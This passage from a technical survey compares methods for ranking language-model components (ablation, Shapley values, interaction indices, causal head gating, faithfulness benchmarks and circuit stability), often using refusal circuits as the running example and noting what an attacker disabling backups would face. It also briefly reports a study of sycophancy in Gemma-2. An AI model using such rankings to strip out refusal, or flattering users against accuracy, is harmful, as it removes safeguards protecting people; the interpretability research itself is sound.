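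Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. They fitted each line to three doses and used it to predict the measurements at two others. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance in those measurements, depending on the model. Normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This is consistent with the earlier estimate of 30%, because swapping one natural activation for another doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream.

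The evidence comes mainly from a single task with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the 81 components for having weights that promote or suppress words related to truth, rather than at random. The balance of counterweights and relays may be quite different elsewhere. A good linear fit over a narrow range shows a gradual response but doesn't rule out other smooth curves, and the response leveled off at doses beyond −1. On the gift task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

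### Can a counterweight also be a backup?

Researchers first described backup heads in the gift task, so it is a natural place to compare the two accounts. When Gong and colleagues removed the three primary heads that copy the right name, the combined direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backups at their original outputs, the model's preference for the right name fell by a further 0.57, so the increase was responsible for part of the repair.

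These results fit the counterweight account in that the backups responded more as more of the primary heads were removed, as one would expect from a gradual rule. But together the backups already supported the right name in the intact model, so they weren't opposing the answer. The term "counterweight" is a little misleading here because it describes only the slope. A head with b = 0.5 and γ = −0.4 contributes 0.1 in the intact model and 0.5 once the core is neutral, so it is a counterweight by definition and also a backup in practice.

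For a ranking, whether a component supports the behavior once the main signal is gone therefore matters more than whether it switches on or follows a fixed slope. The next example compares a pure backup with a pure eraser in two networks where head P adds 1.0 to the refusal score. In one network, the backup, component B, adds 0.7 only if P is missing. In the other, the eraser, component N, subtracts 0.7 only if P is present.

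| Measurement | Backup B | Eraser N |
|---|---|---|
| Intact refusal score | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Direct effect of P | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Change after removing P | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Change after removing only B or N | 0 | +0.7 |
| Change after removing P together with B or N | −1.0 | −0.3 |

P's direct effect and its ablation score are the same in both networks, so neither can distinguish the two cases. With a backup, the ablation score of 0.3 understates how much P contributes in the intact model, and it doesn't show that removing both P and the backup would eliminate refusal. With an eraser, 0.3 accurately measures what P adds after the eraser cancels part of its effect, and there is no backup for an attacker to disable.

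The second component's rank also depends on the case. B scores zero, so it looks irrelevant. Removing N has the largest effect of any single removal, but it increases refusal. A ranking by absolute size would therefore put N above P, and someone who froze the top-ranked component to protect refusal would preserve the component that weakens it. A signed ranking by support for refusal would correctly put N last. If the compensation comes from normalization, there is no second component to rank, and the researcher can correct P's score by holding the scaling fixed.

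Removing the later component alone and then together with P is enough to tell these cases apart, but that component must first be found among hundreds of heads. To find it, Gong and colleagues measure each head's ablation effect in the intact model and again after removing the primary heads, then rank heads by how much the effect grows. This takes two runs per candidate on each prompt, plus two shared runs. In GPT-2 small, single ablation separated the eight backups from other heads with an AUC of only 0.60, while the growth in effect raised it to 0.94. With the scaling held fixed, the AUC was 0.98, so normalization can't explain the result.

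Someone must identify the primary heads before using the method, and the ranking applies only to that set. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, matched to the primary heads in depth and in how much damage their removal caused, the AUC averaged 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

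## What do Shapley values add when components back each other up?

Unlike the method of Gong and colleagues, Shapley values can reveal backup heads before anyone has identified the primary heads. A component's Shapley value averages its effect over every possible choice of which other components to remove. Some of these choices remove the primary heads, and a backup head then matters. But estimating this average takes a very large number of runs, and in many of them the network no longer works.

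### Components as players

The players in the game are the components. The value v(S) of a coalition S is the behavior score when the components in S are intact and all others are ablated. A component's Shapley value is the average increase in score when it joins the components ahead of it in a random order.

The earlier pair of networks with a backup and an eraser shows what this adds to single ablation. In both, head P adds 1.0 to the refusal score but removing it costs only 0.3, because the backup B adds 0.7 if P is missing or the eraser N subtracts 0.7 if P is present. Averaging over the two possible orders gives

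P, in either network: (1.0 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.65

B: (0.7 + 0) / 2 = 0.35

N: (0 − 0.7) / 2 = −0.35

B scored zero under single ablation, but its Shapley value is positive. N's value is negative, so a signed ranking correctly shows that it works against refusal.

In real models, the terms in the average can be very different. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three kinds of sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) in Gemma-2. For each kind, they added a few linked directions to the model's activity on neutral prompts, which reproduced 98% of the change in behavior for flattery, 86% for agreement out of warmth and 40% for agreement to avoid conflict. Yet removing the same directions from sycophantic runs had less than 7% of the effect of wiping out the whole layer. We can't average these percentages because they are measured against different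 effects, but they suggest a signal can be nearly sufficient for a behavior without being necessary.

### Estimating the values from random orders

A model with 1,024 heads has 2 to the power 1,024 coalitions, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. Researchers therefore estimate Shapley values from a sample of orders:

1. Put the components in a random order.
2. Record the behavior score of the intact network.
3. Ablate the components one at a time in that order, without restoring any, and record the score after each ablation.
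4. Credit each component with the drop that followed its ablation.
5. Repeat with new random orders and average each component's drops.

In the toy network with four heads, removing B before A gives B no credit and A 1.0, while removing A first gives A 0.40 and B 0.60. The averages over many removal orders approach the earlier values of 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B.

Each order takes about one evaluation per component, so 1,000 orders for 1,024 heads take about a million evaluations per prompt, compared with 1,024 for single ablation. To rank components over a whole dataset, a researcher can use a different prompt for each order instead of running every order on every prompt. This works because Shapley values are linear, so a component's value for the average score is the average of its values for the separate prompts.

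The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. If the drops for a head have a standard deviation of 0.1, then 1,000 orders give a standard error of about 0.003. That is too large to separate two heads whose values differ by 0.004, and halving the error would take 4,000 orders.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) used two shortcuts to make the method practical for large image classifiers. It scored filters, the neurons of these networks, and replaced each ablated filter's output with its mean.

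**Truncation** stops evaluating a removal order once accuracy falls below a threshold and gives every remaining filter in that order a contribution of zero. In Inception-v3, removing about 10% of the 17,216 filters at random destroyed accuracy, so truncation avoided around 90% of the evaluations.

The second shortcut treats the search for the top k filters as a **multi-armed bandit** problem, in which a gambler decides which slot machines are worth more plays. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each filter's value and continues sampling only the filters whose intervals contain the current kth-largest value, until none remain. In SqueezeNet, a smaller network, this took 8.7% of the samples that ordinary sampling needed, and the rankings from the two methods had a correlation of 0.988.

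The bandit method concentrates its computation on filters near the cutoff, so it can find the top 100 without ranking them. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) still uses this approach to find neurons that matter when a network learns a series of tasks.

Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, used a different stopping rule for the 144 heads in each of two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They stopped sampling a head once they were 90% confident that its value was positive or negative. This is efficient for deciding which heads help with a task, but it can leave the order of two clearly positive heads uncertain.

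None of these procedures needs a gradient, so the behavior score for refusal can be a safety classifier's yes-or-no verdict. Each evaluation then requires the model to generate a full written answer.

### Removing the highest-ranked components

Ghorbani and Zou tested their Shapley ranking by removing filters from Inception-v3. Accuracy fell from 74% to 38% without the top 10 filters, to 8% without the top 20, and to chance without the top 30. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. When they ranked filters by neuron conductance, a method based on integrated gradients, they had to remove twice as many to reduce accuracy to a similar level. Computing the Shapley values took 21 hours on 100 machines, compared with 19 hours for conductance.

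The comparison with single ablation is more relevant to redundancy. Ghorbani and Zou tested four image classes, including zebras and dumbbells. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values for a class reduced the network's ability to recognize that class more than removing the filters with the largest single-ablation effects did. Averaging over coalitions therefore helped to choose a more damaging group of filters, at least for these classes.

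Dropout encourages filters to back each other up during training. A version of SqueezeNet trained with dropout had Shapley values more concentrated around zero, and it kept working after losing almost half its filters, starting with the lowest-ranked. But removing the top 30 still destroyed its performance, so dropout had not made every filter replaceable.

Dixit and colleagues applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers, each containing eight blocks of neurons called experts. Each layer uses two of its eight experts for each token. They sampled 1,000 orders of the 256 experts, which took just under nine days on one GPU. They ranked the experts by their contribution to adding, subtracting and multiplying large numbers, then tested the ranking on grade-school math problems, which the intact model solved about 65% of the time.

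Removing the top 40 experts reduced accuracy to zero, while removing the 70 lowest-ranked reduced it by only 14%, about as much as removing a single highly ranked expert. The ranking therefore carried over from plain arithmetic to word problems. However, this comparison doesn't show that Shapley values were necessary, because ablating experts one at a time might have found many of the same ones.

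One result suggests redundancy within a layer. Removing all but one of the first layer's experts did little harm across the original tasks, while removing that one lowered average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%. But the ranking can't show which experts substitute for which. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual contributions don't reveal overlap, and suggest analyzing pairs.

### Most coalitions are broken networks

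Shapley values give every coalition size the same total weight, so networks with 100 of 1,024 heads intact count as much as networks with 1,000 intact. If a network stops working after losing 10% of its components, about 90% of the weight in the average goes to networks that are already broken.

This weakens the main advantage of Shapley values for redundant components. Suppose that removing component U lowers the score by 0.2 as long as the network works. Components A and B back each other up, so removing the first costs nothing and removing the second costs 0.2. If every coalition worked, U would get 0.2 and A and B would get 0.1 each. But if the network dies after losing a random 10% of its components, U gets credit only when it is among the first 10% to go:

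U: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

A gets credit only if both A and B are among that first 10% and B goes before A:

A: (0.1² / 2) × 0.2 = 0.001

| Share of components the network can lose | Value of U | Value of A or B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.025 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 |

These figures leave out the credit for the final collapse, which all components in a large network share about equally. In a fragile network, the Shapley ranking is therefore close to the single-ablation ranking, and small sampling errors could hide the backups completely. The middle row also applies to Fekete and Bjerva's estimates, because those estimates exclude coalitions with fewer than half of the heads, whether or not the model still worked.

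Researchers can reduce the problem by treating only some components as players and leaving the rest of the network intact. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B three layers, or 96 heads, at a time. A random coalition therefore lacked about 48 heads, less than 5% of the model's total. The scores apply only while the other heads are present, which is also true of any explanation of the intact model.

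Another option is to choose the coalition sizes directly. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026), which scores whole layers, samples a fixed number of coalitions at each of several sizes. If the goal is to delete a quarter of the layers, the relevant coalitions are those that keep about three-quarters of them. Averaging only over coalitions near that size would give up the Shapley value's equal weighting of all sizes, but this seems a small loss when the other sizes don't matter for the decision.

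Coalition scores also depend on what replaces the missing components' outputs, and the effects of an unsuitable replacement can build up when many components are missing. Butler and colleagues set the outputs of missing heads to zero and scaled up the remaining outputs to compensate, doubling them if half of a layer's heads were missing. Ghorbani and Zou replaced missing outputs with their means because zeros would have changed the typical size of the signal.

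Averaging over coalitions doesn't make the choice of replacement matter less. In the earlier example with three heads whose outputs add up, each head has the same effect in every coalition, so its Shapley value equals its single-ablation effect. The different kinds of ablation therefore still give conflicting rankings.

### Substitutes and partners

A Shapley value doesn't show whether components can replace each other or need each other. The usual way to find out is an interaction index, which for components i and j is

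interaction = average over coalitions S of [v(S with both) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)]

S ranges over the coalitions that contain neither component. A negative result means the two together add less than the sum of their separate contributions, as substitutes do, and a positive result means they add more. Different versions of the index weight the coalitions differently, but with only two components, the only such coalition is the empty one.

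| Network | v(none) | v(first) | v(second) | v(both) | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| P with a backup | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.65, 0.35 | −0.7 |
| P with an eraser | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.65, −0.35 | −0.7 |
| One alone does harm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 2 |

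The first three networks have identical Shapley values but would respond differently to an attack. Disabling one component halves the score in the first, does nothing in the second and eliminates the behavior in the third. The interaction index distinguishes these cases. It can't distinguish a backup from an eraser, but the Shapley values can, so both are worth reporting.

The last network resembles an example Ghorbani and Zou use to show why interactions matter, in which a network performs well with both of two neurons or with neither, but badly with only one. The Shapley formula includes all these cases, but if having both neurons is as good as having neither, the positive and negative terms cancel. Both neurons then get a value of zero, even though removing either one alone would be disastrous.

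**Joint ablation** is the simplest test for an interaction. A researcher removes two components separately and then together, and subtracts the sum of the separate damages from the joint damage. The result is the interaction with its sign reversed, measured with all other components intact. A positive result suggests that the two components are substitutes, like the primary and backup heads in GPT-2 small, while a negative result suggests that they need each other or that the score had little further to fall.

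Some papers call the second pattern "redundancy". *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied a network that classifies sprays of particles from physics experiments. Removing two heads with similar outputs together lowered the network's score by 0.732, while the drops from removing each one alone added up to 2.244. Removing at least one of the heads alone therefore lowered the score more than removing both. That is more like the last row of the table than a pair of backups, so similar outputs are not enough to show that one head can replace the other.

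*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) likewise reports redundancy in a medical language model, AlphaMed-8B, where removing selected heads and neurons together did about 24% less damage than the sum of their separate effects. This could also happen if the heads supply information that the neurons need, because removing either would then stop the same signal. The paper presents this single measurement as tentative because nobody has replicated it.

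Yes-or-no scores can also make heads seem to interact when their effects only add up. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested vision-language models on pictures that conflict with the answer the model would otherwise expect. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 heads together changed some of the model's answers, and for 85.5% of those answers, removing any single head would not have been enough. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%. Removing single heads still shifted the margin between the answers, though. If an answer changes only after the margin moves by 2 points, four heads that each move it by 0.5 can change the answer together but not separately, even if they don't interact. Testing for interactions on the margin avoids this error.

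Researchers can test every coalition when the set of components is small. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tested all 1,024 coalitions of ten heads in GPT-2 small on the gift task. This took about 21 minutes on a single processor, including repeats with five samples of prompts. Heads with the same role were mostly redundant, while a pair from the earliest part of the circuit mainly worked in combination.

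Head L4H11 scored only −0.02 under activation patching but had a synergy score of 0.46, which reflects its effect in combination with other heads. Zhang and Wang, however, ranked it seventh in the whole model by its effect when patched alone on this task. Whether single-component tests hide an interaction therefore depends on how the researcher runs them.

### Estimating interactions in larger models

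Pairwise approximations take less computation than full Shapley values. They start from an exact way of writing a Shapley value:

φᵢ = own effect + ½ × (sum of pair effects) + ⅓ × (sum of triple effects) + …

Component i's own effect is what it adds to the empty network. A pair effect is what two components add together beyond their own effects, and a triple effect is what three add together beyond their own and pair effects. A pairwise approximation keeps only the terms for own and pair effects.

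Suppose any one of three heads is enough for refusal, so the empty coalition scores 0 and every other coalition scores 1. Each head's own effect is 1 and each pair effect is −1. The approximation gives each head 1 − ½ × 2 = 0, while its true Shapley value is ⅓. The difference is the head's share of the triple effect, which the approximation leaves out. With four such heads, the approximation would give each one −0.5, and a reader could wrongly conclude that they work against refusal.

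*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) used this approach for the 704 heads of TinyLlama. It included only pairs within the same layer, so it also left out any backup in a later layer. The value of a coalition was the joint entropy of the positions its heads attended to most, which measures how much those positions varied over 500 math problems. This entropy doesn't measure whether the model solves the problems, or any other behavior.

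Bouchaffra's formula also has the wrong sign for pairs of heads, adding half of their shared information instead of subtracting it. If two heads always attend to the same positions and each has entropy H, the pair has entropy H too, so each head's Shapley value should be H/2. The formula gives each head 1.5H. A head can therefore rank high because it has many near-copies.

The omitted terms were also large. In the first layer of GPT-2, the pair effects ranged from about 5.4 to 6.2, and one triple effect had a magnitude of 5.4. Still, removing the lowest-ranked 20% of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing random heads raised it to about 38.0. The scores can therefore be useful for pruning, but they are not good approximations of Shapley values.

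Butler and colleagues estimated interactions without choosing in advance which pairs or groups to test. They evaluated 5,000 random subsets of their 96 heads on 120 history questions, which took about 2.5 hours on one GPU. They then trained a set of decision trees to predict accuracy from which heads were intact, and extracted the largest interactions from the trees.

They used the results to choose which heads to keep and tested the pruned models on separate questions. In early, middle and late layers, their method gave higher accuracy than both a lasso, which assigns each head a single coefficient, and the best of 5,000 random subsets. Interactions between heads in the same layer became much stronger in the late layers, which suggests that separate head scores are less reliable there.

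The decision trees work best when a large interaction among several components comes with smaller ones among some of the same components. They can miss a group that has an effect only when all of its members are present. The sign of an interaction also matters, because it distinguishes components that repeat each other from components that depend on each other. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) measured only the size of interactions between input words. That was enough to show that words within idioms often interact more strongly, but not whether they repeat or depend on each other.

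### Causal head gating

Researchers can also search directly for a set of heads that performs the task. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. They freeze the model and adjust all the gates together to make the correct answers more likely. They then continue from this first fit in two separate runs, one with slight pressure to open the gates and one with slight pressure to close them.

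| Role | Gate under pressure to open | Gate under pressure to close |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High |
| Interfering | Low | Low |
| Irrelevant | High | Low |

The gate of a facilitating head stays open despite the pressure to close because the task depends on that head, while the gate of an interfering head stays closed despite the pressure to open because that head worsens performance on the task. The gate of an irrelevant head follows the pressure in either direction. The procedure takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters, since it trains only one number per head.

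Redundant heads can get different labels in different runs. If either head A or head B is enough to produce the behavior, the pressure to close gates can shut one and leave the other open. One run could then label A facilitating and B irrelevant, and the next could swap the labels. Shapley values would split the credit between them in a single ranking.

Nam and colleagues repeated their procedure with ten random seeds. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of heads they classed as facilitating depended heavily on whether a head had to qualify in every run:

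| Task | Facilitating in every run | Facilitating in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Math | 25.3% | 75.0% |

They conclude that models contain several sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task. Some of the variation could also come from the fitting procedure, which may reach different solutions even when two heads can't substitute for each other. A head that is facilitating in every run is a good candidate for having no backup. If a head is facilitating in only some runs, it may have a substitute, and ablating the two together could confirm this.

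A variant of the method fits the gates to preserve one ability while removing another. Nam and colleagues used it to separate a model's ability to follow instructions from its ability to infer a task from examples. In one test, the model had to turn singular words into plurals, a task they had left out when fitting the gates. Accuracy fell from 98% to zero when the prompt gave an instruction, but only from 98% to 92% when it gave examples. When they tried to remove only the ability to infer a task from examples, accuracy with examples fell to zero, but accuracy with instructions also dropped to 21%. Researchers could use the same approach to look for heads that a model needs to refuse harmful requests but not to answer harmless ones.

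## How can a ranking be tested when no correct ranking is known?

Nobody knows which heads matter most for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, so researchers can't compare a ranking with the correct one. Instead, they test whether it has the properties a good ranking should have. Its top components should account for most of the behavior, and the same components should rank highest when someone repeats the work with other prompts.

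### Keeping or removing the top components

One test keeps the top k components, ablates all the others and measures faithfulness, the share of the behavior that the kept components recover. The opposite test ablates only the top k. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call its result "kill", which equals 1 when ablating the top k does as much damage as ablating every component. The area under the curve of either result plotted against k is a score for the whole ranking.

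The toy network with four heads shows how the two tests can differ.

| Ranking | Faithfulness, keeping the top 1, 2, 3 | Area | Kill, removing the top 1, 2, 3 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, D (Shapley) | 0.74, 1, 1 | 0.81 | 0.30, 0.56, 1 | 0.59 |
| A, B, C, D (integrated gradients) | 0.74, 0.74, 1 | 0.75 | 0.30, 0.74, 1 | 0.63 |
| D, A, B, C (magnitude) | 0, 0.74, 0.74 | 0.50 | 0, 0.30, 0.74 | 0.38 |

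Both tests show that the magnitude ranking is poor, since it puts the unused head D first. But the Shapley ranking does best when we keep heads, and integrated gradients does best when we remove them, so anyone who reports only one of the two curves is in effect choosing a use for the ranking.

A removal test also rewards components that the model needs for everything. Vaidyanathan and colleagues correct for this by removing the same components while the model does other tasks:

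net = kill on the target task (at most 1) − average kill on the other tasks (counting improvements as 0)

If removing ten heads eliminates 90% of refusal and 60% of the model's performance on grammar and arithmetic, the net score is only 0.3.

### A test by ablation favors rankings made by the same ablation

In the earlier example with three heads whose outputs add up, zero ablation ranked P first and counterfactual ablation ranked Q first. Suppose we test the two rankings by removing the top head of each. Each ranking does better when the test shares its assumptions about what should replace a removed head's output. If we insert zeros, removing P does more damage, so the zero-ablation ranking does better. If we insert counterfactual outputs, removing P changes nothing, so the counterfactual ranking does better.

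The choice of ablation also affects published results. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the faithfulness of the best-known circuit for the gift task in GPT-2 small is highly sensitive to details of the ablation, with similar results for other circuits. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper on a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, warns that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-discovery methods.

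Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often faithfulness picks the wrong circuit. They took four circuits previously described in language models, replaced some of the parts at random and compared pairs of circuits of equal size. In each pair, they counted as better the circuit that behaved better on separate prompts, which for most tasks meant giving the same answers as the intact model. They always measured this behavior by resample-ablating everything outside the circuit.

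On the year-range task, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4% of pairs when it also used resampling, and in 53.4% when it used zero ablation. In the pairs misranked with zero ablation, the higher-ranked circuit did worse by 26 percentage points on average. When the circuits came from four automatic discovery methods, faithfulness ranked the worse one higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, even with resampling.

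Geng and colleagues blame the replaced signals, which make the remaining components work under unusual conditions. When they restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 selected cases, the preference switched to the better circuit in 96. But because they judge behavior under resampling, we should expect zero ablation to agree with their standard less often. Zero ablation also wasn't always the worst choice. When they compared the original gift-task circuit with edited versions, it picked the wrong one in 3.9% of pairs, while mean ablation did so in 33.9%.

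### How the MIB benchmark scores a ranking

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a shared benchmark so that researchers would at least use the same test. It covers the gift task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colors and grade-school science questions, in four language models. For each ranking, the benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the connections, replaces the others with counterfactual activations and measures faithfulness at each size. Two numbers summarize the curve:

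CPR = area under the faithfulness curve (higher is better)

CMD = area between the faithfulness curve and 1 (lower is better)

Faithfulness can exceed 1, because a circuit that omits components working against the right answer can outperform the intact model. CPR rewards this overshoot and CMD penalizes it. CPR would therefore suit someone looking for components that support refusal, and CMD would suit someone who wants to explain how firmly the intact model refuses.

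The table gives CMD for edge attribution patching (EAP) and for EAP-IG, which averages gradients along a path. Every test used counterfactual ablation, whatever ablation the ranking was based on. The last column gives the AUC for telling connections inside a known circuit from those outside it, in a separate network that Mueller and colleagues trained to do the gift task with that circuit.

| Method and ablation behind the ranking | GPT-2 small, gift | Qwen-2.5, gift | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit (AUC) |
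|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| EAP, mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| EAP, optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG over inputs, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG over activations, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

Counterfactual ablation gives EAP its best CMD in all three tests. Mueller and colleagues expected this, partly because the resulting rankings come from a setting that resembles the evaluation. In a small network where the right answer is known, EAP does slightly better with mean or optimal ablation. This is only one network, but it adds to the suspicion that counterfactual ablation's advantage in the three tests is partly circular.

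Exact patching has the same problem. Patching each connection separately gave the best CMD for the gift task in GPT-2 small, 0.02, but a poor 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 and an AUC of only 0.28 on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: the method is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and the effects of single connections may not predict the effect of removing many together.

A low CMD is also weak evidence about the very top of a ranking. CMD measures area on a linear scale, so the range from 50% to 100% of connections gets half the weight. Suppose the top 2% of connections recover nothing and the top 5% recover everything. The CMD is then about 0.03, the same as EAP-IG's score in GPT-2 small, although the top 650 or so connections are useless by themselves. The order within the top 0.1% has no effect, because the benchmark never tests a smaller set. Vaidyanathan and colleagues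 use a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to small circuits.

Later entries improved on these results, mostly by small amounts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight methods from three teams. One team recomputed EAP-IG scores on resampled prompts and dropped connections whose scores kept changing sign. The resulting CMD was 0.02 for GPT-2 small and 0.01 for Qwen-2.5 on the gift task, but 0.45 for Llama-3.1 on multiple choice, where plain EAP had scored 0.09.

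Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the scores from several methods. On the private test questions, the averaged scores had a mean CPR of 1.83 over three settings, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG, and both had a mean CMD of 0.03. Differences of a few hundredths mean little here, because each multiple-choice test set has only 50 questions and the CMD reported for EAP-IG was 0.08 on the public set but 0.05 on the private one.

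Newer methods learn a ranking by training instead of estimating each effect from gradients. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) trains and tests its scores on MIB. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the Matryoshka circuits overshoot on the gift task in GPT-2 small, which raises CPR and worsens CMD. Their own learned ranking beat the published Matryoshka circuits on CMD, kill and net.

### How much does a ranking change with the sample of prompts?

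A ranking can pass these tests and still depend heavily on the prompts used to compute it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat each importance score as an estimate from a sample and examine how much it varies. They used the gift task, the year-range task and subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version.

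They first patched every connection in GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean effect. When they used EAP to estimate the effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the estimate adds noise to effects that already vary from prompt to prompt.

An average can be reliable despite such variation. With 1,000 prompts, a connection whose standard deviation equals its mean has a standard error of only about 3% of that mean. It is harder to decide which connections make the cutoff, because many near it may have averages that differ by less than 3%.

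Méloux and colleagues measured this effect with the bootstrap. They built 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random, with replacement, from the original dataset, reran the whole procedure on each, and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new datasets from the same generator. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

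| What changed | Mean IoU | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New dataset from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with an IoU of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections. The overlap was lower in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, and instruction tuning made little difference. Méloux and colleagues conclude from the table that the general mechanism is more robust to shifts in the prompts than the individual connections are to sampling noise. But the rows aren't fully comparable, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the prompts for the subject-verb task. Circuits for that task had errors of 0.73 to 0.76 in the instruction-tuned Llama, so leaving the task out probably lowers the last row's average error.

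Changing the method's settings could matter even more. Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of estimator, averaging rule and ablation in the instruction-tuned Llama, using the median circuit as a reference. On the year-range task, one combination's circuit had an IoU of 0.086 with the reference, meaning that two small circuits of 10 and 28 connections shared three. On the gift task, another combination's IoU was 0.071, with circuits of 9 and 6 connections sharing one.

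Circuits that barely overlapped also had almost the same error. On the year-range task, the errors were 0.20 and 0.19, too close to favor either circuit. On the gift task, both errors were 0.69, so each circuit's answer differed from the model's on more than two-thirds of the prompts. Because both circuits work so badly, their low overlap is weak evidence about whether good circuits would overlap.

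Méloux and colleagues also made counterfactual prompts by adding random noise to the model's input vectors. As they increased the noise from 0.01 to 5, the selected connections changed, and the overlap was most erratic at around 0.2. They recommend testing a range of interventions and explaining the choice of settings.

They mainly propose reporting the average IoU over at least 100 bootstrap samples and calling a circuit stable if that average exceeds 0.8. Two circuits of equal size with an IoU of 0.8 share about 89% of their connections. They stress that the threshold is tentative, and there is no obvious reason for it to be the same for circuits with 10 connections as for those with 1,000.

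Their evidence comes only from models with up to about a billion parameters and from three tasks that follow simple rules, unlike most decisions to refuse. They measured exact effects only in GPT-2 small, on two of the tasks, and the only circuit-finding methods they tested were EAP and its variants. The IoU counts every connection equally, so it could be low even if a few important connections appear in every circuit and only the many minor ones change.

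### Better estimates and different phrasings

Some of this instability comes from the estimator. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, changed how EAP-IG combines gradients. Instead of multiplying the average gradient by the total change in an activation, their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change during that step:

CEAP score = Σ (gradient at step k) × (change in the activation during step k)

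Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 1, and by 0.1 in the second, where the gradient is 0. CEAP gives 0.9, while EAP-IG gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and repeated the comparison for three tasks and four models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG and were about as faithful.

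A better estimator didn't remove the differences between phrasings. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit for each prompt separately and compared prompts written from different templates. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. Circuits also differed between templates on the other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

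This seems to conflict with the IoU of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts, possibly because Méloux and colleagues averaged over whole datasets. Averaging can produce a stable mixture even when individual prompts use different parts of the model, and that mixture may not describe any single prompt well. Wu and colleagues argue that finding one complete circuit for a task may be impossible because people can phrase the task in countless ways. They tested whether training models with mostly zero weights would force the templates to share a circuit. Overlap between templates rose, but so did overlap between unrelated tasks. A ranking for refusal should therefore be tested on kinds of wording that were not used to produce it.

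Wu and colleagues also explain why faithfulness on a single prompt can look very poor. For one prompt, faithfulness was 0.267 away from 1 with 31 connections, but about 80 away when they added more. The cause is usually a denominator close to zero. If changing the prompt moves the intact model's score by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, faithfulness is 21, although the two changes differ by only 0.20. Researchers should therefore check the size of the effect before they discard a circuit over a few extreme values.

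### Leaving unstable components undecided

A researcher can also accept that some components are too unstable to classify. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) delete each example from a dataset with probability p, run any discovery method on what remains, and repeat this many times. A component is "in" if more than a fraction τ of the runs select it, "out" if more than τ leave it out, and undecided otherwise.

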